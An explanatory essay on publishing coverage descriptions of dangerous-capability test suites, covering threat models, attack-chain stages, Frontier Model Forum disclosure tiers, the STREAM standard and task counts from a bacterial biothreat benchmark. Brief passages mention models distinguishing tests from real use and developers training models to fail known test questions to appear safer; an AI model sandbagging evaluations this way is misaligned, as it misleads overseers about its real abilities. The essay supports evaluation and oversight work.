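# Describing what dangerous-capability tests cover without publishing the tests

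## Task suites, threat models and why the tasks are kept secret

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether an AI model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or carry out a cyberattack. AI developers test their own models before release, and government institutes and independent evaluators also test some of them. The developer then publishes results in a model report (also known as a system card or model card) that accompanies the new model. Readers usually learn the scores but seldom see the questions, because the testers hold most of them back. The testers can instead publish a coverage description, which describes what the tests cover by category, stage, count or difficulty without showing the tests themselves. It is still unclear how much an outsider can learn from such a description, especially about what the testers left out.

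According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

### What the testers are looking for

A task suite is a set of questions or exercises used to test for one kind of dangerous ability. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes two biological suites. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on research skills such as interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. Virologists with doctorates wrote the VCT's 322 questions to test practical knowledge of virology laboratory work. Cyber suites rely heavily on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve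 hidden text. Testers can also recruit people to measure uplift, which is how much better they do at a task with the AI than with other tools such as web search. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found, by Zhang's account, that novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices who had only the internet.

Testers need a threat model before they can choose tasks sensibly. A threat model is a written account of who might do harm, by what route, and which AI ability would help them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person without technical expertise who uses an AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Developers' own threat models are often vaguer. Zhang reviewed the published safety policies of twelve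 developers to see what sort of attacker each had in mind. The start-up Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars of computing. Google DeepMind referred to "low to medium resourced actors", and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker. A suite designed to assess the threat from a trained microbiologist needs different questions from one designed to assess the threat from a lone amateur.

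An attacker usually has to complete several stages between the first plan and the final harm, and these stages make up the attack chain. The defence contractor Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain has seven stages, starting with reconnaissance of the target. For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses six: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplification. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) notes that harm often requires an attacker to finish a chain of tasks, only some of which a model makes easier, and that much of the rest depends on physical infrastructure and means of distribution.

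### From a score to a claim about risk

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Testers work out how the AI system could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful act, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, the developer takes action, such as not releasing the model.

A model that solves the tasks has at least the abilities they require. When a model fails them, the developer wants to draw the much larger conclusion that the model would be no real help with the attack. Goemans and colleagues break this inference into a series of claims, each supported by the next. The broadest is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A narrower claim is that the model does not make a novice as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding vulnerabilities. This rests on the test result that the model scored no higher than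 the apprentice baseline on the vulnerability suite. Each step also depends on a further claim, for instance that the list of threat models is complete or that the suite is representative of real conditions, without which a low score shows only how the model did on that set of tasks.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a low score justifies confidence only if three assumptions hold. First, the testers must have considered every relevant route to harm. Second, success at the proxy task must be necessary for success at the real task, so the inference fails if a model can do the real task in some unforeseen way that bypasses the proxy. Third, the testers must have drawn out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. A coverage description gives outsiders some way to check the first two assumptions but not the third. Elicitation is also a growing problem, because models now distinguish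 tests from real use more often, as Bengio and colleagues report.

Some developers have promised complete coverage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review of company policies, quotes one developer's promise to make "a compelling case" that no threat model it leaves untested poses substantial risk. The reviewers gave the policy 25% for the precision of its risk-modelling method, partly because it did not explain how to make that case in practice.

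### Three reasons for secrecy

The most obvious reason to withhold tasks is that some would help an attacker. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone do harm. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, observed that publishing a test of bioweapons knowledge with its answer key would in effect be publishing an FAQ on the subject. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) also warns that other people could fine-tune their own models (train them further) on such a dataset.

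Bricman's remedy was to publish the questions with only hashes of the answers. Experts put each answer through a cryptographic hash function, a calculation that is practically impossible to reverse. Anyone testing a model hashes the model's answer in the same way and checks for a match. The method suits only questions with a single exact and obscure answer, because changing one character produces a completely different hash, and because an attacker can work through a short list of guesses. It therefore does not suit questions about troubleshooting a failed experiment, and it leaves the questions themselves public.

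Readable questions create an attention hazard, the risk that publication draws would-be attackers to an idea they had overlooked. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways of doing harm and an adversary does not know which would work best, so a list of the ones that most worry experts shortens the search, even if every item on it is already in a library. A coverage description carries some of the same hazard, because the name of a category is a very short statement of an idea. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting sorts information about biological tests into three tiers of disclosure and keeps fully specified threat models out of the public tier. But concealment can also do harm. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* concedes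 that its own finding is an attention hazard but defends publication, arguing that hiding the evidence would impede those who have to prepare safeguards.

Contamination is a reason to keep tests secret even if nobody would misuse them. A public test may end up in the next model's training data, and the model then recalls the answers instead of working them out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how this happened to a widely used suite of 500 programming problems. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement for some of the tasks, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the suite.

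*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have not yet had the later training that turns models into assistants. It let each model keep writing after answering a test question, then compared the output with the rest of the test. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, along with their reference solutions, and in one case reproduced a typo from the original. With every leaked item marked wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place among the four to last.

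Leaked answers to a dangerous-capability suite would make a model look more dangerous than it is. It would be worse for a model to look safer than it is, and a developer who knew the questions could cause this by training the model to do badly on them without removing the underlying ability. The UK AI Safety Institute keeps details of its methods confidential because of the risk of manipulation, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. SecureBio, a non-profit evaluator of biological risks, reports only summary statistics so that developers cannot optimise for particular tasks. It also keeps a separate set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest. Even so, *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that a private test set prevents only one cause of misleading scores. A model with tools may, for example, come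 across the answers while taking the test.

These are good reasons for secrecy, but a developer could also use them to hide inadequate testing. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for information hazards may become "a cover for selective opacity". It proposes a public log of which categories of material an organisation has withheld, who signed the decision, and when they will review it.

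### What testers can publish instead

Suppose a testing company worries that AI models will help amateurs burgle houses. Its threat model is a first-time burglar who works alone, wants to rob an empty suburban house, and asks a chatbot for information and a plan. The attack chain has five stages: choosing a house, getting in, searching, leaving, and selling the goods. The company writes 60 tasks and keeps them secret.

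It can still publish a list of its task categories, the number of tasks in each, a mapping of the tasks to the stages of the chain, and the number of tasks at each level of difficulty. For example, "easy" tasks might be ones most adults could do with a search engine, and "hard" tasks might be ones that only a locksmith or an experienced burglar could do.

| Category | Tasks | Stage | Easy | Medium | Hard |
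|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhoods and routines | 16 | Choosing a house | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Locks and windows | 28 | Getting in | 26 | 2 | 0 |
| Alarms | 0 | Getting in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Valuables | 14 | Searching | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Getaway routes | 2 | Leaving | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (no category) | 0 | Selling the goods | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole suite | 60 | | 38 | 16 | 6 |

This table would not help anyone burgle a house, but a company might well publish only part of it. What a reader can find out depends a good deal on which part.

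### Five kinds of gap

A gap is a part of the threat model that the suite does not test, or tests with too few tasks or tasks too easy to support a conclusion. The burglary suite has five gaps, each of a different kind.

The scheme has no category for selling stolen goods, where an amateur might well fail. This is a *missing category*, meaning that the scheme has no place for part of the threat model. A reader who has only the list of categories must compare it with a threat model from elsewhere to find the gap. The mapping makes the gap easier to find because it shows selling as a stage with no tasks. (The Frontier Model Forum planned to map threat models onto its own classification of biological tests for this purpose.) But the mapping can't reveal something that is also missing from the chain of stages. For example, the company's categories and stages both leave out dogs, so a reader who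 doesn't think of dogs won't find that gap.

Alarms are an *empty category*, one that the company names but has written no tasks for. Someone who saw only the list, or only the mapping with its 28 tasks under "getting in", would assume that the suite covers alarms. Only the counts per category show that it has no tasks for them.

With two tasks, getaway routes are a *thin category*. Readers can see this from the counts too, if they have some idea of how many tasks would be enough. A model that could do a fifth of all the getaway tasks anyone might set would fail both of the company's tasks with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so nearly two times in three the company would record a zero for a model with some real ability. With 20 tasks, the chance of a zero falls to 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. This arithmetic treats the tasks as independent. Twenty rewordings of one question are little better than the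 one question, and a reader cannot tell from a count how much the tasks overlap.

Of the 28 lock tasks, 26 are easy, even though the category looks like the strongest part of the suite. Those 26 are *weak tasks*, a term that covers both tasks that are too easy and tasks that miss the real obstacle. Easy tasks are still useful, and Goemans and colleagues recommend starting from the least sophisticated threat models, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. But once every new model gets full marks, the company can no longer tell a slightly useful model from a dangerous one. A reader can spot this problem if the company breaks down the difficulty distribution by category, but the figures for the whole suite (38 easy, 16 medium and 6 hard) look like a reasonable spread.

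It is much harder to detect from outside that a suite misses the real obstacle. The lock tasks might all be questions about how locks work, while amateurs fail because they have to open one by hand, quietly, in the dark. Adding twenty very hard questions about lock mechanisms would improve the difficulty distribution without bringing the suite any closer to the threat. None of the four published items would reveal this gap. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes more generally that performance on one task may be poor evidence of performance on another, even when the two appear related. Somebody has to see the tasks, or at least a description of what they require that is much more detailed than a category name.

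Finally, every task in the suite sits inside a single stage. No task has the model choose a house and then plan a way into that house, or change the getaway plan after the search has overrun. These are *untested links*, joins between stages that no task covers. They matter because the steps of an attack depend on one another. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends multi-step scenarios for cyber testing because they show whether a model can chain actions together and make decisions with partial information. A reader can look for untested links in the mapping if the company assigns each task to every stage it touches. The stage totals here are 16, 28, 14, 2 and 0, which add up to the 60 tasks in the suite, so no task touches two stages. A sum of 75 would have meant that some tasks do, though the reader would still not know which stages they joined. If the company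 instead filed each task under one main stage, the sum would always be 60, and the reader could conclude nothing about links.

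## The Frontier Model Forum's disclosure tiers and the STREAM reporting standard

The company's choice of which items to publish determined what a reader could learn about the burglary suite. Two documents from 2025 are meant to make that choice less arbitrary for biological tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March, sets out what AI developers think they can safely publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), published in August, sets out what readers need to judge a chemical or biological test. Neither document requires a developer to publish how its tasks are spread across the attack chain.

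### Three audiences for a biological test

The tiers, which came out of expert discussions among the Forum's member companies, are precautionary. A detail should reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will not create an information or attention hazard.

The public tier contains the research question, the scientific domain, a general description of the methods, the background of any human participants, the models tested, example tasks, the method of analysis, the main findings and the study's limitations. The tier for trusted networks (government agencies, vetted researchers, other developers, key vendors) contains fully specified threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, and elicitation techniques. The private tier contains training data, private datasets and a model's specific weaknesses. Secret task suites therefore belong in the private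 tier, though the Frontier Model Forum says evaluators may sometimes share them with a trusted network.

The public gets a rough list of categories. A public report can name biology as the domain, mention a sub-domain such as virology in general terms, and describe a test as, for example, troubleshooting laboratory protocols. It should also give one example question with hazardous details, such as the name of the virus, blacked out. But the full threat model is in the trusted-network tier, and for the most severe attacks the Forum would keep it mostly private even from that network, so members of the public need a threat model of their own to spot a missing category.

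The Frontier Model Forum's December 2024 taxonomy of biological tests sorts them by method and by domain. The methods are benchmarks, red-team exercises (in which people probe a model interactively for harmful abilities), and controlled studies of people working with and without the AI. The four domains are scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the automation of biological processes. The taxonomy divides only hazardous biological knowledge into six stages, from ideation to amplification.

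A developer could use this vocabulary to publish the number of its tasks in each domain and stage, and an attacker would learn nothing about the stages that the Forum had not already made public. However, the taxonomy does not assign stages to tests of reasoning and automation. A model's ability to run part of a laboratory process unaided might matter a great deal at one stage and very little at another, and the taxonomy cannot record which. The Forum does not seem to have published its planned mapping of threat models onto the taxonomy. None of the issue briefs in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list up to July 2026 has such a mapping as its stated subject.

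### When results change what a developer publishes

The Frontier Model Forum marks eight of its eighteen items as results-dependent, which means their tier can change with the test results. For example, a developer would normally name the model it tested, but might not if the tests had uncovered an exploitable weakness that significantly raised biological risk. The developer could share details of a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as twelve months. A footnote allows the same flexibility in disclosing the sub-domain, so a developer could decide after seeing the results not to say that it had tested virology.

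This makes omissions hard to interpret. If a model report doesn't mention virology, the developer may have no virology tests, or it may have run some and got alarming results. If the developer named virology in its last three reports, the omission is a clue, which is Bostrom's point about attempts at concealment. Publishing the same coarse fields every time, whatever the scores, would avoid both problems.

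The Forum also reports that "some experts" think developers should be more open when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. One argument is that outsiders need the detail to check the claim. This seems right, because a claim of inability, unlike a claim of ability, depends on the test suite having no serious gaps. A description of what the suite covers is therefore most useful for claims of inability.

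The other argument, that openness is safer in such cases because the testers have already checked that the ability is absent, is weaker. It assumes the conclusion that the outside reviewers are supposed to check. It also leaves out attention hazards, which don't depend on the model, because someone who picks up an idea from a model report can pursue it with a different model, a later one, or none. This second objection mostly doesn't apply to counts of tasks per stage, which contain few ideas.

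If the tests show that a model *has* crossed a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may withhold most of the potentially harmful information and publish little more than an overall risk level. When a company has already added precautionary safeguards, the case for extra openness applies only if it also claims that the model is below a higher threshold.

### What STREAM requires

STREAM stands for "a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its eight authors include researchers at GovAI (a research institute for AI governance), SecureBio, Stanford and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The three lead authors each wrote a separate draft based on an earlier checklist by one of the team, then merged their drafts. They revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then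 graded two recent model reports using a near-final version, so the team could find wording that graders interpreted differently.

Version 1 has 28 criteria in six groups: threat relevance (3), test construction and grading (9), elicitation (3), model performance (3), baselines such as human scores (5), and interpretation of the results (5). Some are alternatives, so a test graded by human experts need not meet the criteria for automated grading. A report gets half a point on a criterion if it includes all the information in a stated minimum, and a full point if it also includes all or most of a longer list. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it gets full marks on every applicable criterion.

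Three of the criteria bear most directly on coverage.

| Criterion | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The type of actor, the misuse vector and the AI capabilities of concern; readers can infer which threat model each test relates to | An explicit link from each test to a threat model and a capability; a brief reason why the test is a suitable measure; any major limits on its relevance |
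| Example item | One item and one answer, with sensitive parts redacted if enough remains to show how complex the task is | Whether the item is representative in difficulty and relevance and, if not, how it differs from the rest |
| Number of items | How many different items the model faced | If these came from a longer test, the length of that test and how the testers chose the subset |

The misuse vector is the broad kind of weapon, such as a known or novel pathogen, or a virus rather than a bacterium. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate each criterion with an invented passage of good reporting. Their example of a threat description specifies a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, for whom specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier. This is much more informative than "low to medium resourced actors", because a reader can then ask whether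 the suite tests laboratory technique and whether the people in the human baseline have a similar education.

STREAM's example test item has the pathogen and the procedure blacked out, but gives the approximate length of the missing passages. It also places the question at the 54th percentile of the test for difficulty, which is the only point on the difficulty distribution that STREAM requires.

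### A complete report on an incomplete suite

McCaslin and colleagues justify the threat-model criterion partly by saying that it helps outsiders "identify any important gaps in the set of risks that evaluations cover". It helps them notice when a whole threat model is missing. If a report describes only novices working with known viruses, for example, a reader can see that nothing in it concerns trained scientists or bacteria. Gaps within a threat model are harder to see, because none of the 28 criteria covers how a test's items are distributed over the stages of an attack or what the whole set of tests leaves out.

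Some criteria come close. For full credit on the threat-model criterion, a developer must mention any major limitation in a test's relevance, and a frank developer might then admit that it had no tasks for some stage. But the requirement holds only "where applicable", and McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a developer has ignored such a clause. A developer that shortens a test must explain how it chose the remaining questions, but doesn't have to say whether the original was balanced. The only breakdown of items that STREAM requires is by answer format, such as the share that are multiple choice.

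The invented passages give more detail about a test's coverage than the rules they illustrate require. In one, the developer states that roughly 30% of its questions concern a narrow set of laboratory techniques that most misuse would not involve. Another gives human experts' scores separately for two topics, which at least shows that the test has questions on both. A real developer could omit both details without losing marks.

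Suppose the burglary company wrote a model report that earned full marks. The report would describe the lone first-time burglar, say that the suite has 60 tasks, and print one representative task, probably an easy question about how a lock works. A reader might well notice that answering this question is very different from opening a lock by hand in the dark. A coverage description could not reveal that gap, which is a real advantage of the example item. But the reader would not learn that the suite has only two tasks on getaway routes and none on alarms or selling the goods.

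If the company reported each category as a separate test, it would have to publish the counts of 16, 28, 14 and 2, because STREAM applies to each test individually. Readers could then see how thinly the suite covers getaway routes. Alarms would still not appear, because the company has no test for them. How much a reader can see therefore depends on how finely the developer divides its suite, which STREAM leaves to the developer.

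McCaslin and colleagues say that their standard grades the reporting, not the tests. They write that a report on badly flawed tests can comply, provided it gives outside reviewers what they need to discover the flaws. But the standard does not ensure that a compliant report gives reviewers what they need to discover gaps in the tests' coverage.

STREAM would fix much of this by adding a criterion that asks developers to list the stages of each threat model and the number of test items that touch each stage, including stages with none. This would fit STREAM's aim of avoiding unnecessary work, since a developer that had planned its test suite around a threat model would already have the figures. The main objection is that publishing a zero would show attackers which stages the developer has not tested, but STREAM already has a way to handle details that are too sensitive to publish.

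### Letting someone else vouch for the missing details

Under STREAM, a developer that withholds a sensitive detail can still get credit for it. The developer has to say in the model report that it gave this specific information to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute. That party then has to provide an attestation, a public statement confirming that it has seen the withheld details and describing what it found. The rule covers any detail that a developer reasonably believes it should not publish, including details not foreseen when STREAM was written. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the rule when they graded three model reports in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*. They accepted an omission only if the developer gave sensitivity as the reason and a third party had attested to the missing material.

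STREAM's approach is a sensible answer to the worry that developers can use information hazards as an excuse to withhold details. It gives no credit for merely stating that details are too dangerous to publish. The public also learns that someone outside the company has reviewed them. Under the Forum's tiers, a developer can share its threat model with a trusted network without telling the public that it has done so.

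An attestation in STREAM stands in for an answer to one of the criteria. This is a weakness because none of the criteria is about coverage, so a developer can get full marks without an attestation about it. An institute could truthfully confirm that the burglary company's redacted example is representative even though the alarms category is empty.

In one of the invented passages, a developer has tested twelve threat scenarios that it cannot describe, and six government biosecurity experts confirm that the testing process "captures the most threat-relevant capability dimensions". This is close to the assurance an outsider would most want, but the standard does not require it. The passage only illustrates how a developer might explain its conclusions. The experts' confirmation also comes without grounds, so a reader who doubted it would have no stage, count or category to dispute. An attestation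 that the published counts are accurate, and that the zeros are not at the stages where novices most often fail, would be more useful to readers.

### How much of a threat model can be public?

The Forum's tiers and STREAM overlap a good deal, and McCaslin and colleagues cite the tiers when they explain what developers should hold back. Neither says much about the four parts of a coverage description.

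| Part of a coverage description | Frontier Model Forum, public tier | McCaslin and colleagues, full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Domain and, in general terms, sub-domain | Capability that each test measures |
| Counts | Not listed | Number of items in each test |
| Mapping to stages | Not listed | Not required |
| Difficulty distribution | Not listed | Whether the example item is typical |

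STREAM and the Frontier Model Forum differ on whether to publish the reasoning that connects a test to a threat. STREAM asks developers to explain publicly why a test is a good measure of the dangerous capability, which scores would count as evidence for or against it, and how the results led to the overall conclusion about risk. The Forum puts detailed interpretation of that sort in the trusted-network tier. It also puts elicitation techniques there, though it notes that many experts would publish them. STREAM asks for a full account of elicitation, or an attestation where the details are too sensitive.

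A developer could follow both the Forum's and STREAM's recommendations on threat models by publishing the actor, the vector and the capability and keeping the rest for trusted reviewers. Those three items are STREAM's minimum, and the Forum restricts *fully specified* threat models, a phrase it does not define. McCaslin and colleagues give examples of what is too hazardous to publish: detailed information on how to acquire a weapon, how to accomplish critical parts of the attack chain, or particular pathogens where the facts are not widely known. The names of the stages in the attack chain do not fall into that category, and the Forum has published a set of them.

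It is difficult to decide how much to disclose of the detail between a list of stages and a full plan, especially which stage is hardest for an attacker and which route worries the testers most. Readers need some of this detail to judge coverage. Two tasks on getaway routes may be plenty if burglars seldom have trouble getting away, and far too few if most of them fail there. But a ranking of routes is also the expert shortlist that Bostrom warned about. STREAM's model threat description names one barrier, laboratory technique, in very general terms, which seems about right for the public version. Developers could publish the stages, the task counts and the broad type of obstacle, and leave the ranking of specific routes to reviewers who can attest that the counts match it.

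### Later versions and the extension to cyber

The Forum wrote its tiers for biology alone, and STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues expected to revise STREAM and thought it would be relatively straightforward to extend to cyber tests. Version 1 was still the latest when Reed and colleagues used it in October 2025, and GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as a standard proposed by GovAI researchers. As of late 2026, STREAM appears to have no second version or cyber edition, and no developer appears to have publicly committed to following it. In practice, outsiders have used it to assess model reports.

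The Forum's list of issue briefs likewise shows no revision of the March 2025 tiers and no cyber equivalent. For cyber, the Forum instead offers companies advice on managing the risk. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that they set out the steps of an attack, state their assumptions about attackers' skills and resources, and find the bottlenecks where AI would help most. It also suggests that they "consider explicitly mapping threat models to capability evaluations". A company that took this advice would have most of a coverage description on file, whether or not it published any of it.

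The report's example of such a mapping links the feasibility of a threat model to an AI model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems for which OpenAI stopped reporting scores because of contamination. Even an uncontaminated score would measure the ability to fix software, which is quite different from the ability to attack it. A table that relied on this kind of mapping would show a result for a stage that had not been tested.

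Cyber testers have an advantage over biology testers because the Forum points them to public frameworks, including the Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. A developer could sort its tasks under those frameworks' headings without giving attackers new ideas.

Governments have produced the closest thing to a set of tiers that covers cyber. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the Canadian government published on behalf of an international group of public evaluation bodies, also distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted actors, and the developers of the system. Unlike the Forum, the Network makes transparency the default and asks evaluators to justify what they withhold. Where a chemical, biological or cyber dataset is too dangerous to release, evaluators should explain how they built and validated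 it, and provide enough metadata for others to assess the results. They might also publish synthetic examples to show the style of a task without revealing a real one. The Network does not specify the metadata, so an evaluator could reasonably provide a count for every stage of the attack chain, or just the number of questions and the date.

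## The Bacterial Biothreat Schema: counts published, tasks withheld

One biological test already has a published count of tasks for each stage of an attack. In December 2025 a team from two companies, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, released three papers on the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3), a set of 1,010 prompts for testing language models. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the hierarchy behind the test, called the Bacterial Biothreat Schema. It gives the number of tasks in each part of the schema, but the team withheld the list of tasks. The third paper reports a trial of the prompts on one model. By comparing the two sets of figures, an outsider can find a thinly covered category and some mistakes.

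### Three complaints about earlier tests

Ackerman and colleagues criticised existing benchmarks on three grounds. First, most are collections of unconnected questions, which miss parts of the threat and the links between those parts. Second, they treat all attackers alike, although information that would greatly help an amateur might be worthless to a state weapons programme. Third, they test only biology, whereas an attacker also has to choose a target, recruit people and avoid the police.

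To illustrate the first complaint, they imagine 100 questions in ten groups of ten, where each group measures a different aspect of risk. One model answers four questions in every group and scores 40. Another answers every question in five groups and none in the other five, and scores 50. The second model looks more dangerous by total score, but it might have scored nothing on the groups that measure potential damage and uplift. Similarly, a model that gives excellent help with half the stages of an attack could be more or less useful than one that gives some help with every stage, depending on where the attacker is stuck.

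By the third paper, the team had added two more complaints about existing benchmarks. Most check whether an answer is right, not whether it is better than what a search engine would provide. Many also use harmless stand-ins for the bacteria historically associated with weapons, and a model may contain more or less information about the real ones.

### From ten experts to 1,010 prompts

The schema has nine categories, which divide into 27 elements and then into 117 tasks. A task is something the attacker has to do, not a question for the model. Below each task are queries, the questions an attacker might want answered to do it. The fifth level consists of prompts, the text that testers give to a model.

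For the burglary company, "getting in" would be a category, "alarms" an element, and "find out what kind of alarm the house has" a task. "Can you tell from the street?" would be a query, and a prompt might add details of a particular house.

The team drafted the categories and elements from earlier research, then asked ten biosecurity experts to look for anything missing or misconceived. The experts' current and former employers included the FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction, the White House science office and the Johns Hopkins school of public health. Their comments showed that an attacker might return to an earlier step or take a different route altogether. The team therefore called it a "schema" rather than the more usual "biothreat chain", which suggests a fixed order.

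The same ten experts listed the tasks. The team asked them for tasks that would stay necessary for at least five years, and told them to leave out any that applied equally to other kinds of terrorism. The experts marked each task as essential or helpful, and as technical, operational or both, and noted whether it depended on the bacterium, the attacker's aims or the route taken. They also rated how much AI might help with each task, from "none" to "extensive".

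Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote the queries. The non-experts were included to ask what an amateur would ask. At least three people worked on each task, or five if the experts had rated the potential for AI help as extensive. They wrote 2,991 queries, about 26 per task. The team cut these to 1,361 by merging near-duplicates and removing queries that were easy to answer without AI or were about terrorism in general.

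*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 7,000 candidate prompts, which people wrote through a web-based process, produced in red-team exercises or took from existing benchmarks. About one in seven remained after the team removed duplicates, tested the prompts for uplift and checked their quality.

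The uplift test matters for coverage because it sets a minimum difficulty. A prompt passed only if a person could not easily answer it with ordinary search tools. The team recorded one of four reasons for each pass: the information might not be on the web, the question needed more analysis than simple searches allow, finding everything might take hours, or the search gave a wrong answer. A filter like this would have removed most of the burglary company's 26 easy lock tasks.

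### What the public can see

Ackerman and colleagues thought the categories and elements were general enough to publish. But they thought an ordered list of the 117 tasks could serve as a blueprint for an attack, so only vetted users may see it. The public version names the elements of the first five categories. Because of a hazard review, it gives only headings for categories 6 to 9: weaponization, delivery and execution, attack enhancement, and operational security (what an attacker does to avoid discovery). People with an established record in AI safety can ask for the full schema.

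Ackerman and colleagues say one advantage of an explicit architecture is that other researchers, developers and policymakers can criticise it. The public can criticise the 16 elements in the first five categories, but can hardly criticise the other 11, or the tasks, of which the paper prints only a few examples.

The counts, however, cover all nine categories. The last column here is a simple division of queries by tasks.

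| Category | Elements | Tasks | Queries | Queries per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bioweapon determination | 3 | 15 | 181 | 12.1 |
| 2. Target selection | 2 | 7 | 91 | 13.0 |
| 3. Agent determination | 2 | 8 | 133 | 16.6 |
| 4. Acquisition | 5 | 24 | 279 | 11.6 |
| 5. Production | 4 | 20 | 268 | 13.4 |
| 6. Weaponization | 3 | 10 | 113 | 11.3 |
| 7. Delivery and execution | 4 | 15 | 171 | 11.4 |
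| 8. Attack enhancement | 1 | 5 | 30 | 6.0 |
| 9. Operational security | 3 | 13 | 95 | 7.3 |
| Whole schema | 27 | 117 | 1,361 | 11.6 |

"Bioweapon determination" is the decision to use a biological weapon at all, and "agent determination" is the choice of bacterium.

The columns add up correctly, and no category is empty. The two largest categories, acquisition and production, contain 44 of the 117 tasks. The four categories whose details are secret contain 43 tasks, more than a third of the schema, and readers see only a heading and three numbers for each category.

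That is still enough to check for a missing category. The Frontier Model Forum's six stages, which run from ideation to amplification, do not include operational security, which the schema treats as a category spanning the whole attack. Someone checking a test against the Forum's list would not notice if the test left out operational security. The most obvious omission from the schema itself is that it covers only bacteria. The team describes it as a pilot that they may extend to viruses and other pathogens.

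There is a smaller discrepancy under acquisition, where the table counts five elements but the published outline lists six. The extra one is the acquisition of knowledge and expertise, with a note that it does not require tasks, presumably because every query in the schema is an attempt to acquire knowledge. That's a reasonable decision, but a reader who thinks amateurs fail mostly for lack of practical skill might disagree, and could learn of the decision only from the outline, not from the count.

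The last two categories have far fewer queries per task than the others. The number of queries depends partly on procedure, so a low count doesn't necessarily mean neglect. Tasks the experts expected AI to help with had five writers instead of three and probably started with more queries.

The team probably also removed many operational security queries when it cut questions about terrorism in general. One discarded example was about covert communication, which bombers and bioterrorists both need. The team set these queries aside for possible use in other tests. This sensibly avoids overlap, but it also means the schema covers less of operational security than its own threat model includes. The table doesn't show this gap, and the paper doesn't include the number of queries removed from each category.

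### Recovering counts from percentages

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tried the prompts on an open-source model. They did not name the model because it refused so few prompts that publicising its results might help attackers.

Fifteen experts graded the responses from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and hazard. (The paper calls the hazard scale "safety", although 10 is the most dangerous score.) The experts also judged how novel each response was and how likely a user was to accept it. A formula combined all five grades into a weighted risk score. The team set two thresholds for concern, a lower one for cautious readers and a higher one for more tolerant ones.

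The paper reports that 124 items, or 10.1% of the total, passed the lower threshold on the weighted score. It also gives 942 as the number of prompt-response pairs the experts had to evaluate. These figures are inconsistent, because 124 is 13.2% of 942.

The results for each category help explain the discrepancy. The paper gives them only as percentages, but each percentage must be a whole number of responses divided by the category's total. For operational security, 6.9% of responses passed the lower hazard threshold. The smallest group that can give 6.9% is 29, since 2/29 is 6.897%. The category's other percentages fit the same denominator: 72.4% is 21 out of 29, 41.4% is 12, 31.0% is 9, and 3.4% is 1.

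Multiples of 29 would also fit, so one category alone isn't enough to determine its denominator. But the same method gives a smallest possible denominator for each of the nine categories, and these add up to 1,228. If 124 items are 10.1% of the total, the total must be between 1,222 and 1,233. A larger denominator in any category would make the total too high.

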